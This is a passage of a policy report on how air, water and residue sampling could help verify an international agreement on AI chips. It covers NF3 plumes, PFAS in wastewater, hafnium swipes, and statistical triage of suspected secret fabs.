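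A few isolated readings are hard to interpret. Engel and Meixner found no obvious pattern in where the air came from during the three NF3 episodes at Taunus, and concluded that the data were too sparse to estimate emissions reliably. A burst lasting a few hours would also barely affect an inversion that averages emissions over months.

In practice the bursts would often be even smaller, because a fab has many abatement units and they rarely all fail at once. The operator could also use public weather forecasts to schedule maintenance for days when the wind blew away from the nearest station. Hiding by shutting down the whole fab on other days would cost much more, because chips take months to make and the machines are designed to run almost continuously.

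### Stations beyond the border

A state suspected of hiding a fab might refuse to allow stations on its territory. The German SF6 source offers a test of what the network would lose without them, because Meixner and colleagues repeated their inversion without some of the stations. The estimates for the south-western area are from Engel and Meixner, in tonnes a year, with uncertainties given as two standard deviations.

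| Stations used | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 | 59 ± 16 | 35 ± 13 | 32 ± 12 | 29 ± 11 |
| All except Taunus and Karlsruhe | 36 ± 20 | 37 ± 19 | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 15 |
| None in Germany | 32 ± 24 | 47 ± 20 | 41 ± 18 | 2 ± 17 |

Estimates using only stations abroad still showed the source in most years, but in 2023 it almost disappeared. The total for Germany in that estimate was 102 tonnes, slightly more than the 89 tonnes estimated with every station, so the foreign data still accounted for the gas without showing where it came from. Germany is also a fairly easy case, since several of its neighbours have stations and the source emits about six times as much as the illustrative fab.

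North Korea is a harder case. Arnold and colleagues used measurements from the Gosan station in South Korea to estimate North Korea's NF3 emissions at 20 ± 120 tonnes for 2014. That uncertainty is as large as the emissions of 24 illustrative fabs. The estimate for 2015 was higher but equally inconclusive. A second station on the other side of the country would help, but North Korea's other land borders are with China and Russia, so one of those governments would probably have to agree to host it.

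Foreign stations are less useful for monitoring the interior of a large country. Measurements at Gosan provide little information about western China, so An and colleagues needed stations inside the country, including four in its western regions, to obtain useful SF6 estimates there. A fab in the middle of the country could be more than 1,000 kilometres from any foreign station.

### Relying on the state's own measurements

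The nine stations that An and colleagues used to measure SF6 belong to the China Meteorological Administration, a government agency, and its laboratory in Beijing analysed the flasks. There is no sign that the agency altered the data, even though the results put China's emissions well above its official reports. But a government hiding a fab would have a much stronger reason to interfere.

The agency wouldn't have to falsify many readings. At 100 kilometres, only about 4% of the samples would contain the plume, and the agency could delete those as contaminated by a local source. It could also falsely report a breakdown, which would be believable because real breakdowns are common enough. The Medusa at Shangdianzi, near Beijing, malfunctioned between 2013 and 2015, and An and colleagues had to use a less precise instrument for those years.

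Some existing practices would make tampering harder. AGAGE's central laboratory in California measures each station's calibration gas before sending it out and again when it comes back. *Quantifying Emissions of Ozone Depleting Substances and Greenhouse Gases* (Weiss, 2024) argues for open sharing of the instruments' own data, mainly to keep stations comparable. With that data, outside analysts could look for missing samples and check whether the gaps tended to occur when the wind came from one direction. Inspectors could also send duplicate flasks to a foreign laboratory, although the state would still control where and when the samples were taken.

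International ownership would reduce the problem but would still require the state's consent. The organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban treaty plans a network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in nearly 90 countries, and many stations already have secure buildings, reliable power and masts. The Ozone Secretariat has explored putting air samplers at some of them, but the stations belong to their host countries, and each arrangement would need a legal review. The Ozone Secretariat reported in 2026 that its advisers had consulted five countries about its own expansion. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam had said they wanted to continue the discussions, while India and Saudi Arabia had not yet said so.

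## What could inspectors measure at the fence or inside a suspected fab?

Good abatement can hide a fab from an air station 100 kilometres away, but probably not from an inspector at the fence. For a release of 5 tonnes of NF3 a year, the plume formula gives about 3,800 ppt at 500 metres downwind. If the operator destroys 99% of the gas, 38 ppt remains, on top of a worldwide background of about 4 ppt. The best laboratory instruments can detect an increase of 0.2 ppt. The formula assumes that the gas leaves near the ground. A 30-metre chimney would cut the reading by a little more than half, but it would still be well above that detection limit.

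### Canisters and infrared beams

Inspectors could fill steel canisters with air downwind of the building, on foot or from a car or drone, and analyse the samples later in a laboratory. They could fill others upwind for comparison. *Identifying an unknown compound in flue gas of semiconductor industry* describes a dispute that led to canister sampling. An automatic analyser had detected organic compounds in a chip plant's exhaust, although the plant's management had said it contained none. Investigators collected the gas in canisters, and laboratory analysis traced the signal to a perfluorocarbon.

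Some gases that are too scarce for a distant network to detect become useful at this range. Fab 8 in New York emitted only 2.8 kilograms of the etching gas C4F6 in 2024, which would add about 0.9 ppt at 500 metres. Background air should contain almost no C4F6, so even this small amount might stand out. A laboratory would first have to show that it can measure C4F6 as well as it measures NF3.

Abatement does not reduce emissions of the fluorinated liquids that cool the machines. One New York fab lost 4.7 tonnes of these liquids in 2024. If all of it was perfluorohexane and evaporated at a steady rate, it would have added roughly 750 ppt to the air 500 metres away. *Trends and emissions of six perfluorocarbons* (Droste et al.) reports that levels of such heavier compounds were highest and most variable in air samples from Taiwan, which suggests nearby sources. This is consistent with emissions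 from Taiwan's electronics industry but does not show which factories were responsible.

Infrared instruments can identify gases on the spot. Each gas absorbs infrared light at its own set of wavelengths, so a beam sent across open ground shows which gases are in its path. *Fully fluorinated non-carbon compounds NF3 and SF6 as ideal technosignature gases* (Seager, Petkowski and colleagues, 2023) is about detecting industry on other planets, but part of its analysis applies here. NF3 and SF6 absorb strongly between 9 and 12 micrometres, where water vapour, carbon dioxide and methane mostly do not. Other halogenated compounds are the gases most likely to be confused with them.

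Sung, Shie and Lu tested two of these open-path instruments for a week on the roof of a chip plant (*Locating sources of hazardous gas emissions using dual pollution rose plots*, 2014). They found CF4, C2F6 and SF6 at levels of parts per billion (1 ppb is 1,000 parts per trillion). For each gas, they took the highest fifth of the readings, noted the wind directions at those times, and combined the bearings from the two instruments. This traced the three fluorinated gases to the plant's own chimneys, and methanol and ammonia to sources outside the plant. A distant station usually can't separate neighbouring sources in this way.

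The owner's permission to work on the roof must have helped. In an earlier investigation of a bad smell, Tsao, Wu and colleagues (2011) ran three infrared beams for three days between a chip plant and the electronics factories around it (*Efficacy of using multiple open-path Fourier transform infrared (OP-FTIR) spectrometers*). Inspectors could use a similar layout on public land if the roads ran in the right places.

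A positive result at the fence would show that somebody nearby was using these gases at the time. That would be strong evidence against a claim that the building was a warehouse, but weak evidence against a claim that it made displays or solar cells. It would also reveal little about which generation of chips was being made. Basu Roy and colleagues' model came within 5% of real fabs' emissions, but it relies on information about each fab's practices that an inspector outside would not have.

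### Aircraft and satellites

Inspectors could look for plumes from an aircraft without going to the fence. *Broad-Area Emission Surveys with Airborne Remote Sensing* (Tratt, Buckland and colleagues, 2019) describes Mako, an infrared camera that flies in a small plane and identifies gases by the heat radiation they absorb or emit. The paper gives detection limits of 0.5 kilograms an hour for NF3, 0.1 for SF6 and between 0.2 and 1.0 for PFCs. These figures assume a wind of 5 metres a second, a temperature difference of 5°C between the gas and the ground, and pixels 2 metres across.

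Five tonnes of NF3 a year is 0.57 kilograms an hour, which Mako could barely detect. With typical abatement, the hypothetical leading-edge fab would release about 0.06 kilograms of NF3 an hour, far below its detection limit. The fab would also release about 1 kilogram of CF4 an hour, which is at the top of the range for PFCs.

| Method | Approximate limit for NF3 | Fab releasing 5 tonnes a year | Same fab with 99% abatement |
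|---|---|---|---|
| Canister at 500 metres, analysed in a laboratory | 0.2 ppt | 3,800 ppt, easy to detect | 38 ppt, easy to detect |
| Open-path infrared at 500 metres | perhaps 4,000 ppt | 3,800 ppt, borderline | 38 ppt, undetectable |
| Infrared camera on an aircraft | 0.5 kg an hour | 0.57 kg an hour, borderline | 0.006 kg an hour, undetectable |

The open-path limit is a rough guess. Good instruments of this kind can detect about 0.4 ppb of SF6, and Mako's limits imply that NF3 is about ten times harder to detect, molecule for molecule.

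Mako's main advantage is speed. It has covered 4,300 square kilometres in a four-hour flight. If two air stations narrowed the search to 1,200 square kilometres, Mako could cover that area in just over an hour. Searching a country the size of Iran once would take about 380 flights.

In surveys of Los Angeles, Mako traced plumes to individual buildings, such as a furniture factory and a car paint shop. It also detected SF6 at an aerospace plant and a research facility, and CFC-11 from foam-blowing at a construction site. Tratt and colleagues give no example from a chip fab. Their list of 90 gases to search for in cities includes SF6 but not NF3 or CF4, so a survey for fabs would need a different list.

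A satellite is very unlikely to detect NF3 or SF6 from one factory. Existing satellites that measure heat radiation have coarse resolution and depend on temperature differences, according to *Mapping ammonia emission plumes using shortwave infrared imaging spectroscopy* (Balasus, Cusworth and colleagues, 2026). That study avoided both problems by using reflected sunlight, and measured ammonia from individual industrial sites in Pakistan and Uzbekistan. Using reflected sunlight probably would not work for NF3 and SF6, because their strong absorption is at the longer wavelengths of heat radiation.

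With no abatement, the hypothetical fab would release 1.4 kilograms of NF3 an hour. A wind of 5 metres a second would take 33 minutes to carry the gas across a satellite pixel 10 kilometres square, so about 0.76 kilograms would be above the pixel at any time. That would add about 7% to the background NF3 above the pixel, which is only 4 ppt. With typical abatement, the rise would be 0.3%.

### Wastewater and river mud

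A fab's wastewater may contain more distinctive chemicals than its exhaust. Jacob, Barzen-Hanson and Helbling (2021), in *Target and Nontarget Analysis of Per- and Polyfluoralkyl Substances in Wastewater*, sampled wastewater at three US fabs just after the printing step, further along the pipe and at the point of discharge. They looked for 25 known PFAS, the long-lasting fluorinated chemicals in some light-sensitive coatings. One, PFBS, reached 8,040 nanograms per litre after the printing step. At the point of discharge, the known PFAS totalled 376 to 623 nanograms per litre.

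A search for PFAS that were not on the standard test's list found 133 compounds. Including them raised the estimated PFAS concentration for one fab from 394 to 78,700 nanograms per litre. An inspector who ran only the standard test would have missed more than 99% of that fab's PFAS.

Some of the unlisted compounds could form a useful fingerprint for chip fabs. *Comprehensive nontargeted analysis of fluorosurfactant byproducts and reaction products in wastewater* identified 83 PFAS, 29 of them new to science, in samples from five Taiwanese chip plants and the treatment works that served them. Some form when the coating chemicals react with the acids, solvents and ultraviolet light inside a fab, and few other industries seem likely to produce the same mixture. But the mixture differs between fabs, so inspectors can't look for the same fingerprint everywhere. Droz, Heron and colleagues (2025),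 in *Practical Guidance on Selecting Analytical Methods for PFAS in Semiconductor Manufacturing Wastewater*, note that the American and Taiwanese researchers found very different classes of PFAS, perhaps because fabs in the two places buy different chemicals.

Water Technology's *PFAS in semiconductor wastewater* reports industry data from 26 fabs, which discharged between 0.002 and 13 grams a day of the PFAS tested, with an average of about 4 grams. Wastewater Digest's *PFAS in semiconductor manufacturing* attributes the variation to differences in products, processes and wastewater treatment. Inspectors could therefore infer very little about a fab's size from the quantity of PFAS it discharges.

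A river quickly dilutes such small amounts. If an average fab discharged into a river carrying 10.6 cubic metres of water a second, the fully mixed concentration would be

4 grams a day / 9.2 × 10⁸ litres a day ≈ 4.4 nanograms per litre

Laboratories can just about measure that, but in a river ten times larger they would probably have to concentrate the sample first. River samples are also hard to interpret because firefighting foam, metal plating and landfills release PFAS too. *The impact of semiconductor, electronics and optoelectronic industries* (2009) presented the first evidence that these industries contaminated Taiwanese rivers with PFAS. Jacob and colleagues cite a level of 51,000 nanograms per litre at a fluorochemical plant in North Carolina and 700 about 120 kilometres downstream. Even the downstream level is higher than that of the known PFAS at the point of discharge from any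 of the three fabs. Inspectors would do much better to sample the pipe or sewer that serves the suspected building.

TMAH, the developer that washes away part of the light-sensitive layer, is present at much higher concentrations than PFAS. In *12-inch Fabs Achieve TMAH Concentration Reduction Target of 2019*, TSMC reported an average below 8 parts per million, against a legal limit of 60. That is still more than 10,000 times the level of known PFAS at the three American fabs. But TSMC had cut the concentration by 73% since 2012, and a secret fab could do the same. Microbes also destroy TMAH, so it would be poor evidence of a fab that closed years ago. *Selection of a Very Active Microbial Community* cites a treatment reactor that removed 95% of it.

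Fluoride is easy to measure but not specific to fabs. Droz and colleagues give a range of 0.66 to 100 milligrams per litre for treated fab wastewater, and some natural groundwater has more fluoride than the low end of that range.

Metals can remain in river mud after a discharge stops. In Taiwan, the Environmental Protection Administration's *Science Park Sewer Systems Effluent Standards* (2012) set limits for indium, gallium and molybdenum only where chip and optoelectronics plants account for more than half of a park's permitted wastewater, which suggests that regulators associate the three metals with those industries. But indium and gallium mainly indicate displays, LEDs and specialised chips, and a fab making AI processors on silicon may use little of either.

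Hsu, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accumulation of heavy metals and trace elements in fluvial sediments*, measured these metals in rivers near Taichung that receive waste from a science park and from older industries. The highest average concentrations at the industrial outlets were 4.6 micrograms per litre for indium, 1.8 for gallium, 227 for molybdenum and 116 for copper. In the water, groups of metals rose and fell together, which suggested that the groups had separate sources. In the mud, all the metals varied with the amount of organic matter instead. River mud may therefore show that industry discharged metals, but not which industry.

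The science park moved its outlet in December 2009, but metal levels in the bed of the river that had received its waste remained relatively high. Hsu and colleagues suggested that the mud might retain metals from the old discharge, though the river also flowed more slowly than its neighbour and still received waste from other sources. PFAS can also remain after a discharge ends, because the most stable ones hardly break down. Some dissolve well and move away with groundwater, while others stick to soil and sludge.

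An operator could keep some of this waste out of the river by reusing more of its water. Fabs in Taiwan recycle about 80% of their water, compared with 10 to 14% in Europe, according to *Semiconductor manufacturing wastewater challenges and the potential solutions via printed electronics*. Recycling leaves a concentrated residue that the operator has to truck away, so inspectors might find the evidence at a waste contractor instead.

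### Ducts, pumps and drains

An inspector who wiped the floor of a chip fab to collect samples would be working in one of the cleanest rooms in the world. A common standard for chipmaking allows about 3,500 particles of half a micrometre or more per cubic metre of air, while ordinary indoor air may contain millions. Filters clean the air continuously, workers wear full suits, and staff routinely wipe surfaces. The cleaning removes the kind of dust that settled for years at enrichment sites, and a thorough wipe before an inspection would look normal.

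Chemical residues in a fab collect downstream of the machines. Vacuum pumps, usually on the floor below, draw unused chemicals out of each chamber, and some of these chemicals form powder in the pumps and exhaust pipes. Scrubbers collect fluoride and fine silica. Wafer-polishing machines wash metal particles into the drains. Inspectors should therefore take swipes inside pipes and drains, preferably where maintenance crews rarely clean.

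Four metals are plausible markers of advanced production:

| Element | Use in advanced chipmaking | Other common uses | Most informative place to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tin | Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light sources, some light-sensitive coatings | Solder, food cans, display coatings | Exhaust of a printing machine |
| Hafnium | Insulating layer in transistors since about 2007 | Jet-engine alloys, reactor control rods, cutting torches | Exhaust of a deposition machine at a fab that declares only older chips |
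| Cobalt | Linings and caps for copper wiring | Batteries, cutting tools, magnets, pigments | Polishing drain |
| Ruthenium | Linings in some of the newest wiring, coatings on EUV mirrors and masks | Hard disks, resistors, chlorine production | Polishing drain or deposition exhaust |

Tin is the most abundant of the four in a fab with EUV machines, which print the finest patterns. An EUV machine makes its light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The droplets are about 27 micrometres across, so the machine uses some 13 grams of tin an hour, or more than 100 kilograms in a year of continuous running. It catches nearly all of this tin, but hydrogen flowing through the light source can carry a little into the exhaust. Tin on the floor of an electronics factory is almost worthless as evidence because it could come from solder. Modern solder usually also contains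 some silver and copper, so nearly pure tin inside a vacuum pipe would be more suspicious. Finding no tin would not clear the fab, because chipmakers can make fairly advanced processors without EUV by printing each layer in several passes.

Hafnium may be the best test of a false declaration. Chips from the 90-nanometre generation, which reached the market around 2004, generally don't need it. Natural dust contains roughly one part hafnium to 35 or 40 parts zirconium, so a particle with a much higher proportion of hafnium probably came from refined material. But hafnium would not distinguish a leading-edge fab from one using fifteen-year-old technology, and some memory chips contain both hafnium and zirconium.

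Cobalt has too many other sources to mean much. Ruthenium is much rarer in ordinary dust, but a hard-disk factory would have it too.

The case for these markers is based on how fabs work, and it needs field trials like those the IAEA ran for uranium in the early 1990s. In a trial, inspectors could take swipes from leading-edge fabs, older fabs and other electronics factories, label them only with code numbers, and ask laboratories to tell them apart. They would also have to test how long the residues survive cleaning.

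### Why there is no isotope to check

Even with a perfect test, finding hafnium would be weaker evidence of chipmaking than finding enriched uranium is of enrichment. Unlike enrichment, chipmaking mostly rearranges atoms chemically, without changing their isotope ratios. Hafnium on a wafer has practically the same mix of isotopes as hafnium in a jet engine, and the fluorine in NF3 has only one stable isotope. Evaporation and deposition can shift some elements' isotope ratios very slightly, but so can natural processes and other industries.

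Fabs buy some materials with altered isotope ratios. Many use a gas enriched in boron-11 to implant boron into silicon. Finding that ratio inside a machine would be quite specific evidence of chipmaking, but it wouldn't show how advanced the fab is, because older fabs use the gas too and the supplier, not the fab, changes the ratio. Outside the machine, ordinary boron from the glass fibres in cleanroom filters could easily swamp the trace.

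Without a ratio that the process creates, inspectors have to rely on which elements they find together and where. This makes it harder to rule out contamination from elsewhere. Chipmakers buy a lot of second-hand equipment, and a used deposition machine could bring hafnium into a legitimate older fab, much as imported centrifuge parts brought highly enriched uranium into Iran.

As an invented example, suppose inspectors would find hafnium in 95% of fabs secretly making advanced chips and in 10% of honest older fabs. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, so finding hafnium would raise the estimated probability that a fab is secretly making advanced chips from 10% to about 51%. That would justify asking for the machine's purchase records but would not prove a violation.

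### What an open door would show

Inspectors who can walk around a working fab have little need for chemical analysis to recognise it. An EUV lithography machine is about the size of a bus and weighs well over 100 tonnes, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells them. An electron microscope shows the size and shape of the transistors on a wafer. A large AI processor can cover about 800 square millimetres, so a 300-millimetre wafer may hold only about 60, few enough to count by eye. The glass masks carry the chip's patterns, and the factory's software records which steps each batch went through.

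With access to the machines, inspectors can also measure the gases before the outside air dilutes them. EPA (2016) reported five days of such tests at IBM's fab in East Fishkill, New York, in December 2008. The team measured exhaust from two etching machines to find out how much CF4 and SF6 the abatement equipment destroyed.

Chemical sampling is more useful when the state limits what inspectors can see. If a state locked part of a fab, as Iran locked part of the Kalaye site, inspectors might still be able to swipe a shared exhaust duct or a drain downstream of the closed room. The state could object that residues would reveal trade secrets, because competitors would value knowing which materials the fab uses. A laboratory could reduce that problem by reporting only whether it had found elements on an agreed list.

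An emptied fab would probably still be recognizable from its architecture, because cleanrooms need huge air-handling systems, floors that resist vibration and a supply of very pure water. Residues in the remaining ducts and drains might show whether the missing machines had used hafnium or ruthenium. If the operator had removed the pipes too, inspectors could test the soil and the sewer for PFAS, which may have persisted there.

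Disputes about past use would be harder to settle. A state might admit that advanced chips were once made in a building but insist that production stopped before an agreement took effect. Inspectors could not tell from hafnium residue when it was deposited. A residue can at best give the earliest date that chips could have been made there, and only if it comes from a material that chipmakers recently began to use. To establish when production stopped, inspectors would need electricity bills, delivery records, satellite images or testimony from people who worked there.

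## How could effluent evidence be used in an agreement on AI chips?

Effluents could help inspectors decide which buildings to visit and could support evidence from intelligence agencies or suppliers' records. They would be weak evidence of how many chips a declared fab makes. The main published proposals rely instead on intelligence and on monitoring the few companies that supply fabs.

### How the proposals would find a hidden fab

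*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) lists three ways to look for secret fabs. States would use satellites and other intelligence to look for signs of construction. Inspectors would monitor fab suppliers' sales for undeclared purchases of materials or chipmaking machines. If a site the state had not declared looked suspicious, inspectors would visit it, which is called a challenge inspection.

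Baker also considers environmental sampling but sees "no obvious analogues for AI" to the particles that centrifuges scatter. This holds for data centres, whose chips give off heat but no unusual substance. NF3 from fabs, however, is a partial analogue.

Other proposals focus on the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips and their supply chain to searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread one training run across many small sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification: security features in chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. None of the six involves effluents. Each layer should be able to verify compliance on its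 own once fully built. Effluent monitoring could not do this, so it would fit better among the less robust supplements they mention, such as satellite images.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would provide for monitoring of key inputs and of facilities "producing or potentially producing AI chips". Because of the word "potentially", inspectors might only have to show that an undeclared fab could make AI chips. The draft leaves the methods to an annex, which could include air sampling. It also recognises each state's own "remote-sensing capabilities", including aerial ones, which would seem to cover an infrared gas camera on an aircraft. The draft counts chips as advanced from the 28-nanometre generation onwards, and most contract chipmakers started using hafnium at about that point, so hafnium in an exhaust duct would be relevant evidence.

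*Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would send auditors to the few factories that can make AI chips and would also search for chips made before the agreement. The group estimates that they could trace 98.5% of those older chips. A data centre hiding the other 1.5% would release no fab gases. The estimate does not show how likely a secret fab is to escape detection.

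A secret fab could be small. At 1,000 wafers a month, with 60 large AI processors on each wafer and only one in five working, it would make 12,000 processors a month. The draft treaty requires states to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This 1,000-wafer fab would be about a twenty-sixth the size of the hypothetical leading-edge fab. By the same emission factors, it would release about 460 kilograms of NF3 a year without abatement and about 20 kilograms with typical abatement. An air station would have to be within about ten kilometres to detect the smaller amount.

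### Choosing which buildings to inspect

Suppose that a country has 500 sites that could plausibly be a fab, and one of them is. A gas test flags the hidden fab with a probability of 80% and each innocent site with a probability of 5%. Inspectors should expect 0.8 true alarms and 499 × 0.05, or about 25, false ones:

chance that a given alarm is the fab = 0.8 / (0.8 + 25) ≈ 3%

The alarms would leave inspectors about 26 sites to examine instead of 500, with a one-in-five chance that the fab is not among them.

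Suppose inspectors also have suppliers' records, which sometimes suggest where missing chipmaking machines went. The records have a 70% chance of pointing to the hidden fab and a 2% chance of pointing to any given innocent site. The table shows what happens if inspectors visit only the sites that both kinds of evidence flag.

| Evidence required before a visit | Expected false alarms | Chance that a flagged site is the fab | Chance of missing the fab |
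|---|---|---|---|
| Gas alone | 25 | 3% | 20% |
| Gas and suppliers' records, with unrelated errors | 0.5 | 53% | 44% |
| Gas and heavy electricity use, with related errors | 12.5 | 4% | 44% |

The last row assumes that electricity use also flags the hidden fab 70% of the time, but that half of the sites with false gas alarms use a lot of electricity too. This could easily happen if most of them were display factories. Electricity use would then add almost nothing to the gas test, however accurately inspectors measured it.

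Requiring both kinds of evidence more than doubles the chance of missing the fab. Inspectors could avoid much of this increase by driving past all 26 sites with air canisters and saving formal inspections for the few that still looked suspicious.

Inspectors would probably have to save special inspections for cases with much stronger evidence than a 3% chance of a violation. Baker notes that the IAEA rarely makes special inspections, because states generally think it should have credible evidence of a violation first. It did not make one in Syria even after Israel bombed a building that, according to news reports, had contained a reactor.

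An agreement on chips would therefore need smaller steps, such as a right to ask for an explanation. Baker finds that such requests have sometimes worked because convincing cover stories are hard to invent. Syria said that some suspicious material was for shielding radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but according to the shipping documents it was for filtering acid. A state would have similar trouble explaining why a warehouse was releasing NF3.

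The politics could be harder when the suspected state is a great power. Under the draft treaty, an Executive Council would approve challenge inspections and make proactive decisions by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, these rules would let either country block an inspection on its own territory. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. Gas readings that a state could not explain would make its refusal harder to defend.

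Inspectors would also want to know how much finding nothing should reassure them. *Verification for International AI Governance* lists the burden of proof for negative claims among the challenges of verifying AI agreements. Suppose inspectors think there is a 10% chance of a hidden fab somewhere among the 500 sites. If they follow up every gas alarm thoroughly and find no fab, the chance falls to about 2%. But if good abatement means the test would catch a fab only 10% of the time, the chance falls only to 9%.

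### Supporting a specific accusation

The same test is much more informative about a building that inspectors already suspect. If a tip makes them 30% sure that it is a fab, a positive result raises this to 87% and a negative one lowers it to 8%.

Most nuclear investigations also began with tips. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, intelligence agencies were the main or only source of the initial information. In the fourth, Iraq, the UN Security Council gave inspectors exceptional powers.

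Intelligence agencies often can't reveal how they learned of a suspected violation, and the accused state can dismiss their claims as disinformation. Air samples are easier to share, and inspectors could divide each one among several laboratories, including one that the accused state chooses. Being able to share the evidence may be the best reason to collect effluent samples even when an intelligence agency is already confident that a violation occurred.

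The accused state could still claim, with some plausibility, that someone had faked the plume. A fab releasing 50 kilograms of NF3 a year emits less than 6 grams an hour, which a person could release from a small cylinder beside the building. Sampling for several gases, on several days and on every side of the building, would make a plume much harder to fake. Inspectors could also invite the state to collect its own samples at the same time.

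### Checking a declared fab's output

A state might find it easier to make extra chips at a declared fab than to build a secret one. Inspectors could check for extra chips by comparing the gas the fab used with the number of wafers it declared. This is similar to the material balance that nuclear inspectors use to look for missing uranium. They take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with the amount on site.

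Suppose a leading-edge fab declares 300,000 wafers a year but makes 330,000. The extra 30,000 could hold 1.8 million large AI processors, including faulty ones. If the fab uses NF3 at the same rate as the hypothetical one, it needs about 0.72 kilograms per wafer.

| Quantity of NF3 per year | Expected for 300,000 wafers | Actual, for 330,000 wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Used by the fab | 216 tonnes | 238 tonnes |
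| Leaving the machines unreacted | 11.3 tonnes | 12.5 tonnes |
| Leaving the fab after 96% abatement | 0.45 tonnes | 0.50 tonnes |

Accurate purchase records would show 22 tonnes more NF3 than the declared wafers require. If the operator falsified the records, inspectors who measured the exhaust would still find about 10% more NF3 than they expected.

But a 10% difference has many innocent explanations. If abatement destroyed 95.6% of the gas instead of 96%, a compliant fab would also emit 0.50 tonnes. If its abatement units were off 1% of the time, it would emit 24% more than expected. Inspectors would therefore need reliable records of when each unit was running. They could avoid both problems by measuring the gas before it reached the abatement equipment, but the amount there depends on the process. A compliant fab that left 18% of the NF3 unreacted after etching, instead of the standard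 16%, would have 12.4 tonnes leaving its machines.

Differences between products make the result even less certain. Suppose that half of the declared wafers carry a simple chip that takes 0.60 kilograms of NF3 per wafer, and the rest carry a complex chip that takes 0.84. The operator could account for all the extra gas by claiming that the complex chip's share had risen to 80%. It could also improve the process without telling anyone. If it cut the gas used for cleaning by 12% per wafer, it could make 330,000 wafers with the NF3 that inspectors expected for 300,000.

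The fluorine in the fab's waste is a better check on the purchase records. The extra 22 tonnes of NF3 contain about 18 tonnes of fluorine, which could leave the operator with another 36 tonnes of calcium fluoride to dispose of. Inspectors would also have to account for the fluorine in the fab's hydrofluoric acid. Even with a perfect balance, they would know only how much fluorine the fab had used, not how many wafers it had made.

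The emissions that fabs already report to environmental agencies would not help much, because they are calculated from purchases. A fab that gave false purchase figures would therefore report false emissions that matched them.

Counting wafers is simpler, because the operator would need 30,000 extra blank wafers and inspectors could check deliveries from the companies that make them. Baker suggests monitoring production with instruments on the machines or their power supply, watching the fab's purchases, and continuously checking what leaves the site. Gas measurements could supplement these methods if the operator hid extra machines in a closed room but connected them to the main exhaust.

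Gas is much better evidence at a fab that is supposed to be shut. The draft treaty would halt the production of AI chips wherever inspectors could not monitor it. If a fab had closed completely and inspectors had checked that no stored gas was leaking, fresh NF3 in its exhaust would be very suspicious. But if the fab had switched to making other chips, it would still release the same gases.

### Trade secrets, stations and money

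Detailed gas records would reveal part of a chipmaker's recipe, and continuous exhaust records could show competitors when production rose or fell. One solution would be a sealed instrument in the duct that reported only whether emissions were within an agreed range. Baker and colleagues discuss a similar idea for data centres, where sensors would measure power use and a secure computer would compare it with the declared work. They expect operators could get around such devices until researchers make much more progress.

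Nuclear inspections offer some precedent for protecting secrets. Baker points out that inspectors work without seeing much of the valuable research behind centrifuges and missiles. States also accepted the risk of having inspectors and their equipment physically close to sensitive information.

The parties would have to decide whom to trust with the data from air stations. The draft treaty would create a Coalition Technical Body to coordinate verification, while the United States and China would also carry out their own. The technical body could own the stations and give each government a duplicate of every sample. Publishing the measurements immediately would help a cheating state learn which plumes the network could detect, but keeping them secret would make accusations less believable. A reasonable compromise would be to give each government an encrypted copy immediately and publish the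 data a year later, so that anyone could check that nobody had altered them.

Using existing scientific stations would be cheaper than building separate ones, but a government that feared an accusation might stop sharing its measurements or close a station. Researchers who study the ozone layer and the climate would then lose the data too. Separate stations would avoid this risk.

The scientific network may not be dependable, as the proposed cuts to NASA's Earth science budget showed. Even a temporary closure could matter, because if a secret fab started up while a nearby station was closed, the station's normal readings would already include the fab's gas when measurements resumed.

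Under the draft treaty, members of the Executive Council would fund the technical body through assessed contributions. This funding might be steadier than research grants, but at first only the United States and China would contribute, and either could weaken the monitoring by paying late.

### Does supplier tracking make it unnecessary?

Tracking suppliers has a large advantage because few companies can equip a leading-edge fab. Only ASML makes EUV machines. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors also need. A secret fab would have to buy, steal or replace what these companies supply. Tracking can also reveal the fab before it opens, when there is no exhaust to measure. Even NF3 is easier to track through purchases than through emissions, since the hypothetical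 fab would buy 226 tonnes a year and emit only half a tonne with typical abatement.

Effluent monitoring adds more when the other methods miss more secret fabs. Suppose supplier tracking and intelligence together detect 95% of secret fabs, and effluent monitoring independently detects 30%. Adding effluent monitoring would cut the undetected share from 5% to 3.5%. If the other methods detected only half, it would cut that share from 50% to 35%.

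Supplier tracking is most likely to fail in a country that can make its own chipmaking machines and gases. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging domestic supply chain. But a country like that also has many lawful fabs and display factories, which makes it the hardest place to tell which facility a plume came from. A plume would be easier to detect in the much cleaner air of a country with no electronics industry, but that country would have to import nearly everything for a fab, so supplier tracking should work well there. This is a strong argument against building a large air-monitoring network just to find fabs.

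It is a much weaker argument against sampling at particular sites, which costs little. Collecting and analyzing ten canisters of air from each of the 26 suspicious sites would cost $260,000, even at an assumed $1,000 per canister. The 75-station network that could detect only a poorly abated fab would cost at least $80 million over five years.

The legal right to take samples may be harder to obtain than the money to do so. Baker observes that all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with an incomplete system whose gaps states can close quickly when they have the political will. An agreement on chips could include sampling rights from the start, even if inspectors seldom used them. A state already under suspicion is unlikely to grant them, as Iran's refusals at Kalaye showed.
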